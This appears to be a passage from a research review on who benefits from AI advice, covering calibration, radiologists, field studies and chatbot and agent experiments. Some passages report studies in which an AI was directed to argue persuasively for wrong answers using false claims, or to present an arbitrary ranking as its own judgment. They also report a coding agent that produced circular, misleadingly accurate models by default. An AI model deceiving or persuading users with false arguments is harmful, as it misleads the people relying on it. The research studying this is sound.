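Among equally accurate participants, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from AI advice. Calibration made no detectable difference to accuracy without AI, which makes sense, because knowing how often you are wrong doesn't help you guess a stranger's age until you have a second opinion to consider.

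For example, suppose a woman judges 60% of faces correctly, the AI judges 76% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 68% of the time, so she should switch to its answer. But if she believes she is right 85% of the time, she will conclude that the AI is right in only 36% of their disagreements. She will then keep her own answer every time and stay at 60%, when she could have reached 76% by switching. She could make this mistake even if she knew exactly how accurate the AI was, because it comes from overestimating her own accuracy.

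People with low accuracy have the most to gain from an AI like this, but they also tend to be the most overconfident, so they miss some of the benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimated how much this matters by comparing predicted accuracy at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking.

| Situation | Accuracy gap between the two |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 5.84 points |
| AI, with people's actual calibration | 3.86 points |
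| AI, with everyone perfectly calibrated | 2.30 points |

The AI reduced the gap by 34%. A calculation suggests that it would have reduced the gap by 61% with perfect calibration, but the researchers didn't improve anyone's calibration. The calculation assumes that calibration itself causes the difference in gains between well and badly calibrated people, and that this difference would stay the same if the badly calibrated people changed.

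#### Calibration or just less confidence?

About 80% of participants were overconfident, so the better calibrated of two equally accurate people was usually just the less confident one. Less confident people may follow advice more often without being any better at judging it.

The appendix supports this explanation. Among equally accurate participants, those whose overconfidence was one standard deviation higher gained 2.5 points less when the AI was right. They also seem to have lost 1.9 points less when it was wrong, although that difference could be due to chance. Overconfident people apparently followed the AI less in both situations, which hurt them overall because the AI was usually right. If both figures held for other AIs, overconfidence would help people using an AI that was right less than about 43% of the time.

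Underconfident people should have the opposite problem and follow too much wrong advice. But the experiment had too few of them to test whether their miscalibration did as much harm.

The measure of calibration also uses only averages. A person who is right on 70% of photographs and gives 70% confidence on every one gets a perfect score, even with no idea which answers are wrong. Like knowing an AI's track record, this kind of self-knowledge helps people decide how often to switch to the AI's answer, but not on which photographs.

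The experiment's findings do, however, hold up well against doubts about how it measured skill. A score based on 80 photographs depends partly on luck, which tends to hide part of the relationship between skill and gain. When Caplin and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated effect of accuracy more than doubled and that of calibration rose by about a third. Participants with lower scores on a short reasoning test had also seemed to gain more, but that difference disappeared after the correction.

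### Does calibration matter for radiologists?

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among all 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. He discloses that he co-authored the paper by Caplin and colleagues, so this is not an independent check of their findings.

Martin counted a radiologist as right if their probability was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. By this measure, average accuracy across the 15 tasks was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. He measured each radiologist's accuracy and calibration on all the patients they assessed without AI, except the patient for whom he was calculating the gain.

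| Measures included | Effect of higher accuracy | Effect of better calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.009 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Each number is how many percentage points the gain changes with an increase of one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if no real relationship existed.

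Accuracy alone has a fairly weak relationship with the gain, and calibration alone has none. Both relationships appear when Martin includes the two measures together, probably because more accurate radiologists also tend to be better calibrated. Their accuracy leaves them fewer errors to correct, but their calibration may help them use advice better, so each effect hides part of the other. Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the effect of accuracy growing from −1.6 to −2.2 points when they accounted for calibration.

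The stronger result for accuracy therefore applies to radiologists who are equally well calibrated. The first figure, −0.339, is the relevant one for whether the least accurate radiologists gained the most, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Combining the estimates gives the approximate gains that each analysis predicts for people one standard deviation above or below average on both measures.

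| | Judging ages | Reading X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate, well calibrated | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Less accurate, badly calibrated | +7.0 | +0.7 |
| More accurate, well calibrated | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| More accurate, badly calibrated | +2.7 | −0.7 |

The order is the same in both columns, but radiologists gained much less. Their gains are also a poor guide to individual cases, because a half-point shift is barely noticeable when the gain on a single patient has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

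#### How well does the result hold up?

Martin reports 15 variations on his main analysis. Both relationships keep the same direction in all 15 (the expected sign is reversed in the one that uses overconfidence instead of calibration). Accuracy remains statistically significant in 12, but calibration or its substitute is significant in only six. Some variations use far fewer radiologists, so a real effect of this size would often not be statistically significant in them.

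Two of the weaker results are harder to attribute to sample size. When Martin gave each radiologist equal weight, the estimate for calibration hardly changed but was no longer quite significant (p = 0.054). When he replaced his calibration score with a common alternative that compares probabilities with outcomes within ten ranges, the relationship was weaker and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

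The relationship with calibration was strongest, at 0.81 points, among the 35 radiologists who read every X-ray without AI and then again with it. Some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look. Among the 33 who read the same X-rays under all conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, the estimate was 0.15 points and not statistically significant.

Martin also ran the analysis on 140 radiologists from a list that came with the code for the 2024 analysis, though he couldn't confirm that they were exactly the same group. The estimates fell to −0.431 for accuracy and 0.337 for calibration, and neither was significant.

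Martin hadn't registered the analysis in advance. His first version, from June 2026, used only the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without AI, and he called it a replication. The later version covers all the radiologists and no longer has "replication" in its title. The results go in the same direction in both versions, which is reassuring, but the versions share data, so they count as one piece of evidence. A new group of radiologists, with an analysis fixed beforehand, would be a much better test.

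### People who overestimate their scores

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested whether overconfidence leads people to reject good advice. They focused on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate their ability. They gave 249 online participants multiple-choice logic questions with four options each. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. The AI was right on four of the six.

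| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The researchers conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely on the AI too little and do worse as a result. But they used the same six questions to group people and to measure their performance, so the comparison has the same problem as the example at the start of this section.

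Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of getting each of six questions right, and everyone guesses that they got four. Those who happen to get three or fewer will count as overestimators and average 42% accuracy, while those who happen to get five or six will count as underestimators and average 87%. Chance alone can produce a larger gap than the one in the table. Chance can also make overestimators look bad at using advice, because anyone who rejects correct advice scores lower and is more likely to have overestimated their score.

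The last row of the table is a sign that this happened. People who trust themselves too much should be especially likely to keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, but the overestimators did this least often.

A second set of six questions provides a better comparison. The reported results cover 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then completed a short tutorial. Those who had underestimated their first score got 55% of the new questions right, and those who had overestimated it got 51%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 27 points to 4. The tutorial may have contributed, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

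The former overestimators still switched to the AI's answer less often, in 36% of disagreements compared with 48%. They accepted less correct advice (36% against 45%), but now they also kept more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong (52% against 30%). Overconfident people would be expected to behave this way, and the pattern matches the results of Caplin and colleagues. With so few people and questions, though, the difference in switching could be due to chance.

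### Where the results really conflict

The 2024 analysis and Martin's seem to disagree about whether less accurate radiologists gain more, but they measured different things. Suppose an abnormality is absent, and a radiologist lowers their probability from 45% to 5% after seeing the AI's prediction. This is a large improvement in the 2024 analysis but no change in Martin's, because the radiologist was already on the right side of 50%. A move from 55% to 45% is a small improvement in the 2024 analysis, but in Martin's it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

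The two studies' conclusions about accuracy alone are also more similar than they appear. In both, less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, but the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. Martin's clearer result comes from adding calibration, which the 2024 analysis didn't test as a predictor.

The results for radiologists and for people judging ages differ more, but they may still be consistent. By the accounting formula, less accurate people gain more only to the extent that people switch to the AI's answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, so AI would do little to narrow the gaps in accuracy between them.

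The chess players in Lebanon are a more serious exception, since the lower-rated half gained no more from the master's advice than the higher-rated half. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the ratings came from earlier games.

It is also uncertain how well calibration measured without AI predicts what people do once they use it. In one study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence predicted accuracy less well among participants who had asked a generative AI for advice. In a second study, receiving advice had no such effect. The researchers suggest that choosing to rely on the AI, rather than just seeing its advice, weakens the link between confidence and accuracy.

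All the AIs in this section's main experiments were more accurate than most of the people they advised. With a less reliable AI, the least accurate people can lose the most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a maths task on which help from ChatGPT lowered scores, particularly for people with low ability, who had trouble recognising its false or misleading answers.

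## Who gains from AI advice in real work?

At work, people often have to decide when to ask for AI advice, choose among several suggestions and carry out the one they picked, and they may be held responsible for the result. Field studies test advice under these conditions, and their results differ on who benefits. In some studies beginners gain most, in others stronger performers do, and in one the gains go to people in mid-career.

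### Productivity and accuracy

The best-known result in favour of beginners comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied call-centre workers who had help from generative AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) lists it among several experiments in which the weakest workers benefited most.

That study measured productivity, which can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a medical coder, who translates patients' records into standard codes, processes 10 charts an hour and gets 90% right. With AI she processes 13 and gets 80% right, so she produces 10.4 correct charts an hour instead of 9. Beginners may also gain speed because the AI saves them from looking things up, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. The accounting formula from the first section therefore doesn't predict who will gain most in productivity.

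### Task experience and seniority

Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2019), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied AI for medical chart coding at a publicly traded company. They separated workers' experience with this specific task from their seniority, although the two usually go together. Workers with more task experience gained more from the AI, but senior workers gained less than their junior colleagues.

Wang and colleagues attribute senior workers' smaller gains to lower trust in the AI, not to seniority itself. They think this distrust probably came from broader job responsibilities. A plausible explanation for the effect of task experience is that someone who has coded thousands of similar charts can quickly see whether a suggested code fits.

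People usually gain both task experience and seniority over their years in a job, so a study that measures only years can't separate the opposite effects of the two. This may be one reason years of experience didn't predict which radiologists benefited from AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

### IT workers in mid-career

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that experience makes people both better at using an algorithm and more averse to it. They expected skill to grow quickly at first and then level off, and aversion to be strongest among experts. They therefore predicted that people with moderate experience would gain the most.

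Allen and Choudhury tested this with 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. When an employee reports a problem, a support worker normally searches a library of more than 7,000 sets of instructions, picks the right one and follows it. A new tool listed the sets that seemed to match and carried out whichever one the worker selected. The worker sometimes had to correct details first, such as a server address. Each worker had four problems to solve by hand and four to solve with the tool, usually the same four.

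| Years of IT experience | Workers | Change in problems solved with the tool | Same comparison, first encounters only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21.2 points | −29.4 points |
| Over 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Over 6, up to 9 | 26 | +19.8 points | +21.1 points |
| Over 9 | 38 | −5.1 points | +4.8 points |

The third column fits the theory, since only the two middle groups gained (the veterans' small loss could be due to chance). The last column leaves out problems that workers had already tried with the other method, leaving about half the data, and the gain for workers with three to six years' experience disappears. The difference between the veterans and the group just below them could also be due to chance. The beginners' loss holds up best, and the researchers hadn't expected it.

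Wrong advice can't explain such a large loss. The tool's first recommendation was right about 90% of the time, so even workers who followed every wrong one would have lost at most about 10 points. The figures for all 153 workers suggest other causes. Workers selected the right instructions in 79.6% of cases, but would have done so in 90.2% if they had always taken the first recommendation. They avoided a wrong first recommendation in 3.6% of cases but turned down a right one in 14.2%. In about another 9%, they selected the right instructions but still didn't solve the problem, which could happen if they left a wrong detail uncorrected.

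When workers rejected a correct recommendation, they usually sent the problem back for someone to solve by hand later. The experiment counted this as a failure, but in ordinary work someone would probably have solved many of these problems, so the results exaggerate the harm done by caution. The experiment also compared two ways of working, because people using the tool couldn't fall back on the manual method, as they could in the usual experiment where people answer, see advice and then answer again.

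#### Why workers sent problems back

Beginners and veterans seem to have had different reasons for sending problems back. The problems beginners returned were harder than the ones they attempted, taking their peers about nine minutes longer on average. Veterans returned both easy and hard problems. In interviews, beginners said they didn't know enough to handle some problems. They thought it would be easier to solve a problem by hand than to repair the damage if the tool got it wrong.

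Veterans said they understood how a change to one system could affect others, and felt responsible for the consequences. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for senior chart coders. But Allen and Choudhury treat their analysis of the reasons as exploratory, and people's accounts of their own decisions may leave out other causes, such as overconfidence.

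The veterans' caution may also have been partly justified. Staff said that finding the right instructions could easily take 30 minutes. If a correct recommendation saves that much time and the tool is 90% accurate, accepting every recommendation saves time only if fixing a wrong one takes less than four and a half hours on average. A mistake in resetting a password would probably take less time than that to fix, but a mistake that brought down an important server might take longer. The company also gave senior staff different problems, based on the harder work they normally did. If reliance is judged by accuracy, their refusals of correct advice count as under-reliance, even where checking by hand was worth the delay.

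Nobody had told the workers how accurate the tool was. Allen and Choudhury suggest that beginners might have accepted more of its recommendations if they had known, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Choosing from a list of suggestions

A shopkeeper who asks how to increase profits may get several reasonable ideas but have no way to look up which is right. Otis and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave about half an assistant on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received business training guides, but almost none mentioned using them. The researchers tracked revenue and profits for about two months.

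In a study by Otis and colleagues, an AI assistant had no detectable effect on business owners' average performance. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made owners whose initial performance was in the lower half do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those in the upper half do over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after correction for multiple tests.

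The researchers compared owners who had the assistant with owners in the same half who didn't, so regression to the mean can't explain this difference.

#### Same advice, different choices

Weak and strong performers used the assistant about equally often and asked about similar subjects. The average owner received about 24 suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained one model to predict from the questions whether an owner was in the weaker or stronger half, and another to predict this from the assistant's answers. Neither did better than always guessing the larger group, but only 275 owners used the assistant, so the models could have missed subtler differences.

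The owners' descriptions of what they had changed did differ. Among weaker performers, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 22.8). Stronger performers with the assistant used about 20% more uncommon words than those without it, which the researchers take as a sign that their changes were tailored to the business. One of these owners found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

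The researchers conclude that stronger performers were better at picking out useful suggestions. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and the other half would lower them by 10%. An owner who chooses at random gains nothing on average. One who picks a good suggestion 75% of the time gains 5% on average, and one who does so only 25% of the time loses 5%.

An inability to judge suggestions therefore isn't enough to explain why the weaker performers lost money. Either the typical suggestion was bad for their businesses, or they tended to choose the worse ones. Price cuts might appeal to someone unsure what to do because they are easy to understand and need no planning. But owners weren't randomly assigned to cut prices, so the experiment doesn't show that discounts caused the losses.

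This explanation also came after the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues proposed that weaker performers asked for help with harder tasks. The later explanation fits the text evidence better, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it sorted owners by revenue and profits, which also depend on location, money and luck. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, so few of the stronger performers had long experience. The stronger performers may have chosen more specific changes because they could afford them. Testing owners' business knowledge before the experiment would have helped to separate the effect of expertise from that of money.

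A current model might make fewer poor suggestions than GPT-4. But the assistant's only information about a business came from the owner, and a better model would still depend on the owner for it.

### When advice replaces knowledge

Advice that supplies what experts already know should help novices catch up. Clancy adds in *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* that this works only if novices can do the rest of the job. If the remaining steps also require expertise, experts may gain more because they can use the new information.

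Suppose a mining firm must find a promising site and then get permission to dig there. A newcomer finds a site 10% of the time and an established firm 30%, but with a good map either firm finds one 40% of the time. When permits are easy to get, the newcomer obtains one 50% of the time and the established firm 90%. When permits are hard to get, the figures are 5% and 80%. Multiplying the chances of the two steps gives each firm's overall chance of success.

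| Firm and permits | Success without map | Success with map | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer, easy permits | 5% | 20% | +15 points |
| Established firm, easy permits | 27% | 36% | +9 points |
| Newcomer, hard permits | 0.5% | 2% | +1.5 points |
| Established firm, hard permits | 24% | 32% | +8 points |

The same map helps newcomers more where permits are easy and established firms more where they are hard.

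#### Satellite maps and gold

A study of real maps found a similar pattern without any AI. In *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj (2015) studied how satellite images from NASA's Landsat programme affected the search for gold. The images show faults and other geological features that often occur near deposits. From 1972, firms could order them by post for a modest fee. Before that, they had to pay for a survey by plane. Technical failures and cloud delayed usable images of some areas, so Nagaraj could compare discoveries in areas that had usable images with discoveries in areas that didn't.

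The images nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries, and Nagaraj reports that the effect was especially strong for new firms, whose market share rose from about 10% to 25%. If total discoveries doubled from 100 to 200 and these shares applied to them, new firms would have gone from 10 discoveries to 50 and established firms from 90 to 150. New firms would have grown much faster in proportion, but established firms would have made more additional discoveries. Whether novices or experts "gain more" can therefore depend on whether a researcher compares proportional or absolute gains.

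The advantage for newcomers also depended on location. Clancy reports that in the quarter of areas where regulation and other institutional barriers made exploration most expensive, the images didn't help new firms, while established firms still benefited. Nagaraj ranked the areas using a survey of managers from 2014, decades after the first images, so the result depends on the ranking not having changed much.

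Established firms have more money, lawyers and knowledge, and any of these could help them get through regulations. The study is therefore good evidence that a prediction is more valuable to those who can complete the other steps, but weaker evidence that knowledge explains the advantage.

#### Genes and false leads

Clancy also describes two studies of how drug companies responded to published research linking genes to diseases. Kao (2023) found that companies likely to have similar data of their own responded only about 40% as strongly to the new findings as others did. The public information partly duplicated what these companies already knew.

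Tranchero (2023) examined whether companies could tell real links from false ones. About 85% of the links failed to appear again in later studies, but companies often filed patents based on them anyway. Companies that had published research on the gene filed more patents after links that held up, but not after links that didn't. Of these field studies, this one comes closest to showing that knowledge helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But it compares companies, not people, and those with published research may also have had better laboratories or unpublished data for checking the links.

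### Which explanations have researchers tested?

None of these studies randomly varied the condition used to explain its results. Nagaraj compared the same kind of map in different places, so the evidence is strongest for the idea that advice helps novices when it replaces expert knowledge and the other steps are easy.

| Possible reason for the difference | Evidence so far | What a direct test could vary |
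| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice replaces expert knowledge or complements it | Comparisons between firms in gold exploration and drug discovery | Whether people get help with the step experts do best or with another step |
| The user must choose among suggestions | Exploratory analysis of what Kenyan owners wrote | Whether people receive one suggestion or several |
| Senior workers have more responsibility | Lower trust among senior chart coders, and interviews with IT workers | Who must answer for mistakes |
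| Errors become visible | No direct test in these studies | How soon people learn whether the advice was right |

How easily people can see errors could matter a great deal. An IT worker can often see quickly whether a problem has gone away, but a shopkeeper whose profits fall by 10% may blame the weather, a competitor or the economy, and keep following the same kind of advice. If novices depend more than experts on outcomes to learn which advice to trust, quick feedback should help them most. It could also backfire if one obvious mistake makes people abandon a tool that is usually right. Allen and Choudhury found no significant differences in learning between workers with more and less experience, but their sessions lasted only four hours and they didn't vary the feedback.

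## Does the pattern hold for chatbots and AI agents?

Most of the AI advice in the previous sections was a label, a number or a single recommendation. A chatbot also gives reasons and answers objections, and an AI agent can carry out a task in several steps and hand over finished work. The person then has many claims to check instead of one, and the result may be wrong because of a step they never looked at.

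Suppose an AI writes a report with 20 claims, each 97% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one claim is wrong. A reader who catches 80% of wrong claims reduces the chance of a remaining error to 11%, while one who catches 20% reduces it only to 38%. Knowledge could therefore matter more for a long report than for a single label, if people use it to check the claims. They may not, because checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

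Fluent prose may make the problem worse, as the language-model explanations in the dermatology experiment seemed to do. Sánchez thinks it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### A hidden error in a finished analysis

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a task from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They all used the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and handed in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanations.

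The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving. This made it easy to commit an error called label leakage. Suppose the agent labels everyone who works long hours and sends few messages as a leaver, then trains a model to predict leavers from their hours and messages. The model will match those labels almost every time because it only has to recover the agent's own rule, but it will have learned nothing about who really leaves. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in one prompt, it made this mistake by default, and the resulting model had an apparent accuracy of about 90% or more.

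Of the 20 notebooks, 11 contained label leakage. Five of the others had no trained model, so the error occurred in 11 of the 15 notebooks where it was possible. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it.

Ma and colleagues measured expertise with 28 self-ratings of experience, practice and confidence in data science. They counted eight participants as experts, including all five data scientists, and the other 12 as novices.

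| | Experts | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran all the code and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which data their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained a model with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

(The averages leave out a few people who had produced too little to assess.)

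The experts understood their work much better than the novices did, but they were hardly better at avoiding the hidden error. One more faulty notebook among the experts would have raised their error rate to 83%, above the novices' 78%. Still, the only two participants who recognised the problem were data scientists. Two novices also produced models without leakage, but neither recognised that a model could be circular in this way.

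#### Checking or finishing

Experts more often explored the data themselves, broke the task into steps and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted its output. Four participants, all experts, challenged the agent's results in detail. Their notebooks scored 62% for validity but only 16% for completeness. The nine participants who reviewed the work superficially, three of them experts, scored 52% for validity and 79% for completeness.

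One designer sent the agent only two messages, first asking for a plan and then asking whether the result met the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he scored zero for understanding. One of the data scientists who recognised the leakage problem got full marks for understanding, but his notebook was only 12.5% complete. Across the group, people who kept more control over the work tended to understand it better (a correlation of 0.73) but complete less of it (−0.59).

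The time limit probably made this trade-off worse. Job applicants had several days for the same assessment, and the experts might have finished a sound analysis with more time. Whether half a sound analysis is better than a complete but circular one also depends on how it is used. A manager can ask for more time to finish the sound analysis, but may act on the circular one without realising that its accuracy figure is meaningless.

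Being an expert didn't help people who didn't apply their knowledge. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them passed the work to three more agents, looked at none of their intermediate steps and ran out of time to review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he told the researchers. The designer asked the AI to check its own work, and another novice had agents criticise each other's work, but neither found the leakage.

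Ma and colleagues also asked participants to review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them caught most of the mistakes visible in the text, but almost nobody caught the mistakes that required comparing the text with the results. For example, no participant objected when the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

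This is a small exploratory study of one task at one company, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses. It has no comparison with people doing the main task without AI, so it can't show whether experts or novices gained more. Some of the novices probably couldn't have built any model on their own. The agent gave them a complete notebook, but it often contained a false result that they didn't know enough to question.

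### Arguing with an assistant that is always wrong

Participants in Ma and colleagues' study had no answer of their own before they saw the agent's work. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did record participants' first answers, so its experiments are closer to the usual sequence of answer, advice and second answer.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and average accuracy was about 49%, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI, spending up to five minutes on each. The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants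 and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The AI argued for the wrong answer, so every switch to its answer was over-reliance. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

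| Share who gave up their right answer | Learned the correct answer after each question | Didn't learn the correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, AI right four times before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, AI wrong four times before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, AI right four times before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, AI wrong four times before | 6% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a right answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of an AI that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance).

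Conversation may also have helped. In the first four rounds, students without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Discussion seems to have given students arguments to test, which a bare answer doesn't. But this difference wasn't detectable in the first conversation, and each student had an AI that was either always right or always wrong, so its earlier arguments may have contributed. Even when students rejected false claims, they didn't trust the AI any less in the final round.

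#### Confidence and self-rated expertise

Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments to see who resisted false arguments. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI persuaded about 82% of those who were right and 83% of those who were wrong, so they could barely judge the advice. Among people who were 90% confident, it persuaded about 60% of those who were right and 77% of those who were wrong. The gap between r and w, as defined in the first section, therefore grew from 1 percentage point to 17.

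People who are both confident and right probably know something about the question, so this looks like an effect of knowledge. Confidence alone was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Self-rated expertise, however, didn't predict resistance. People who rated themselves higher in physics, logic or probability started out more accurate and more confident on those questions, but the AI persuaded them just as often. Enjoyment of effortful thinking was a better predictor. In the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch.

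This is weak evidence against an effect of real expertise. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", and most participants were psychology students, so the study mainly compares people who knew little physics with people who knew slightly more. Physicists might well have done better. The test also measures resistance to persuasion in general, so if people who knew more accepted more true arguments and rejected more false ones, the two differences would have cancelled out.

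### Investors and an arbitrary recommendation

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found some sign that self-rated expertise does matter. They asked 240 people in the United States who had invested in shares to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss their ranking with an AI built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again.

The researchers compared 152 people who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors with 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved between them, from 0 for identical rankings to 4 for the most different ones. On average, participants started 2.65 away from the AI's ranking. The less expert group moved 1.40 closer to it and the more expert group 0.96. If both groups started at the average distance,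 they closed about 53% and 36% of the gap, respectively.

The less expert group also changed their ranking more often, in 52.0% of cases compared with 38.6%. These differences point in the same direction as Yaniv's history experiments, in which less knowledgeable students gave advice more weight. But Rahman and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis as a main test, and neither difference was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

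The experiment can't show whether moving was a mistake, because the researchers chose companies that investors could reasonably put in any order. They also assigned the AI's ranking by rotating through all six possible orders, so its recommendation contained no information about which company was best, even though the AI presented it as its own judgment. After the conversation, confidence in their ranking rose by 8.8 points out of 100 among the less expert investors and by 4.0 among the more expert ones. This difference did hold up after correction. Some of the extra confidence may have come from talking through the evidence, but it couldn't have come from the quality of the recommendation.

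### Physicians with a language model

Professionals can also make too little use of a chatbot. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomised trial, tested whether a language model improves physicians' diagnoses. According to a later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour. Half had only their usual reference sources, and the others could also use the language model.

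The physicians' median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access to it gained about an eighth of what they could have gained by copying it. The score also covered their reasoning and the next steps they proposed, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made similarly poor use of a more accurate AI.

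That trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians did improve modestly on patient-care tasks. It also notes that most such trials use written cases, which already contain the information a physician would normally have to collect. An AI's score on these cases may therefore overstate how well it would do in a consultation.

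#### When the advice is wrong

The clearest figures on wrong advice to doctors still come from advice given as labels rather than chatbot answers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. When the category was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

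In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the same tendency among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. All the participants had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the group's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial compares physicians who receive some erroneous recommendations with those who receive only correct ones.

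This comparison combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Suppose a physician would diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, accepts right advice on half of the rest, and rejects all wrong advice. Accuracy would be 85% with right advice and 70% with wrong advice, and the 15-point gap would come entirely from the loss of help. The mammogram figures have the same limitation. Measuring over-reliance separately would require a third group that receives no advice.

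In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Both trials recruited only trained physicians, so they can't show whether people with less medical knowledge would be easier to mislead.

### What is expertise worth when the AI is more accurate?

The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues scored lower than the AI, and more experts may do so as AI systems improve. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and an AI 97% of the time, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI is right and the expert wrong on 97, and the expert is right and the AI wrong on 27.

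| How the expert uses the advice | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Accepts 40% of right advice and 10% of wrong | 38.8 | 2.7 | 93.6% |
| Accepts all of it | 97 | 27 | 97.0% |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong | 87.3 | 8.1 | 97.9% |
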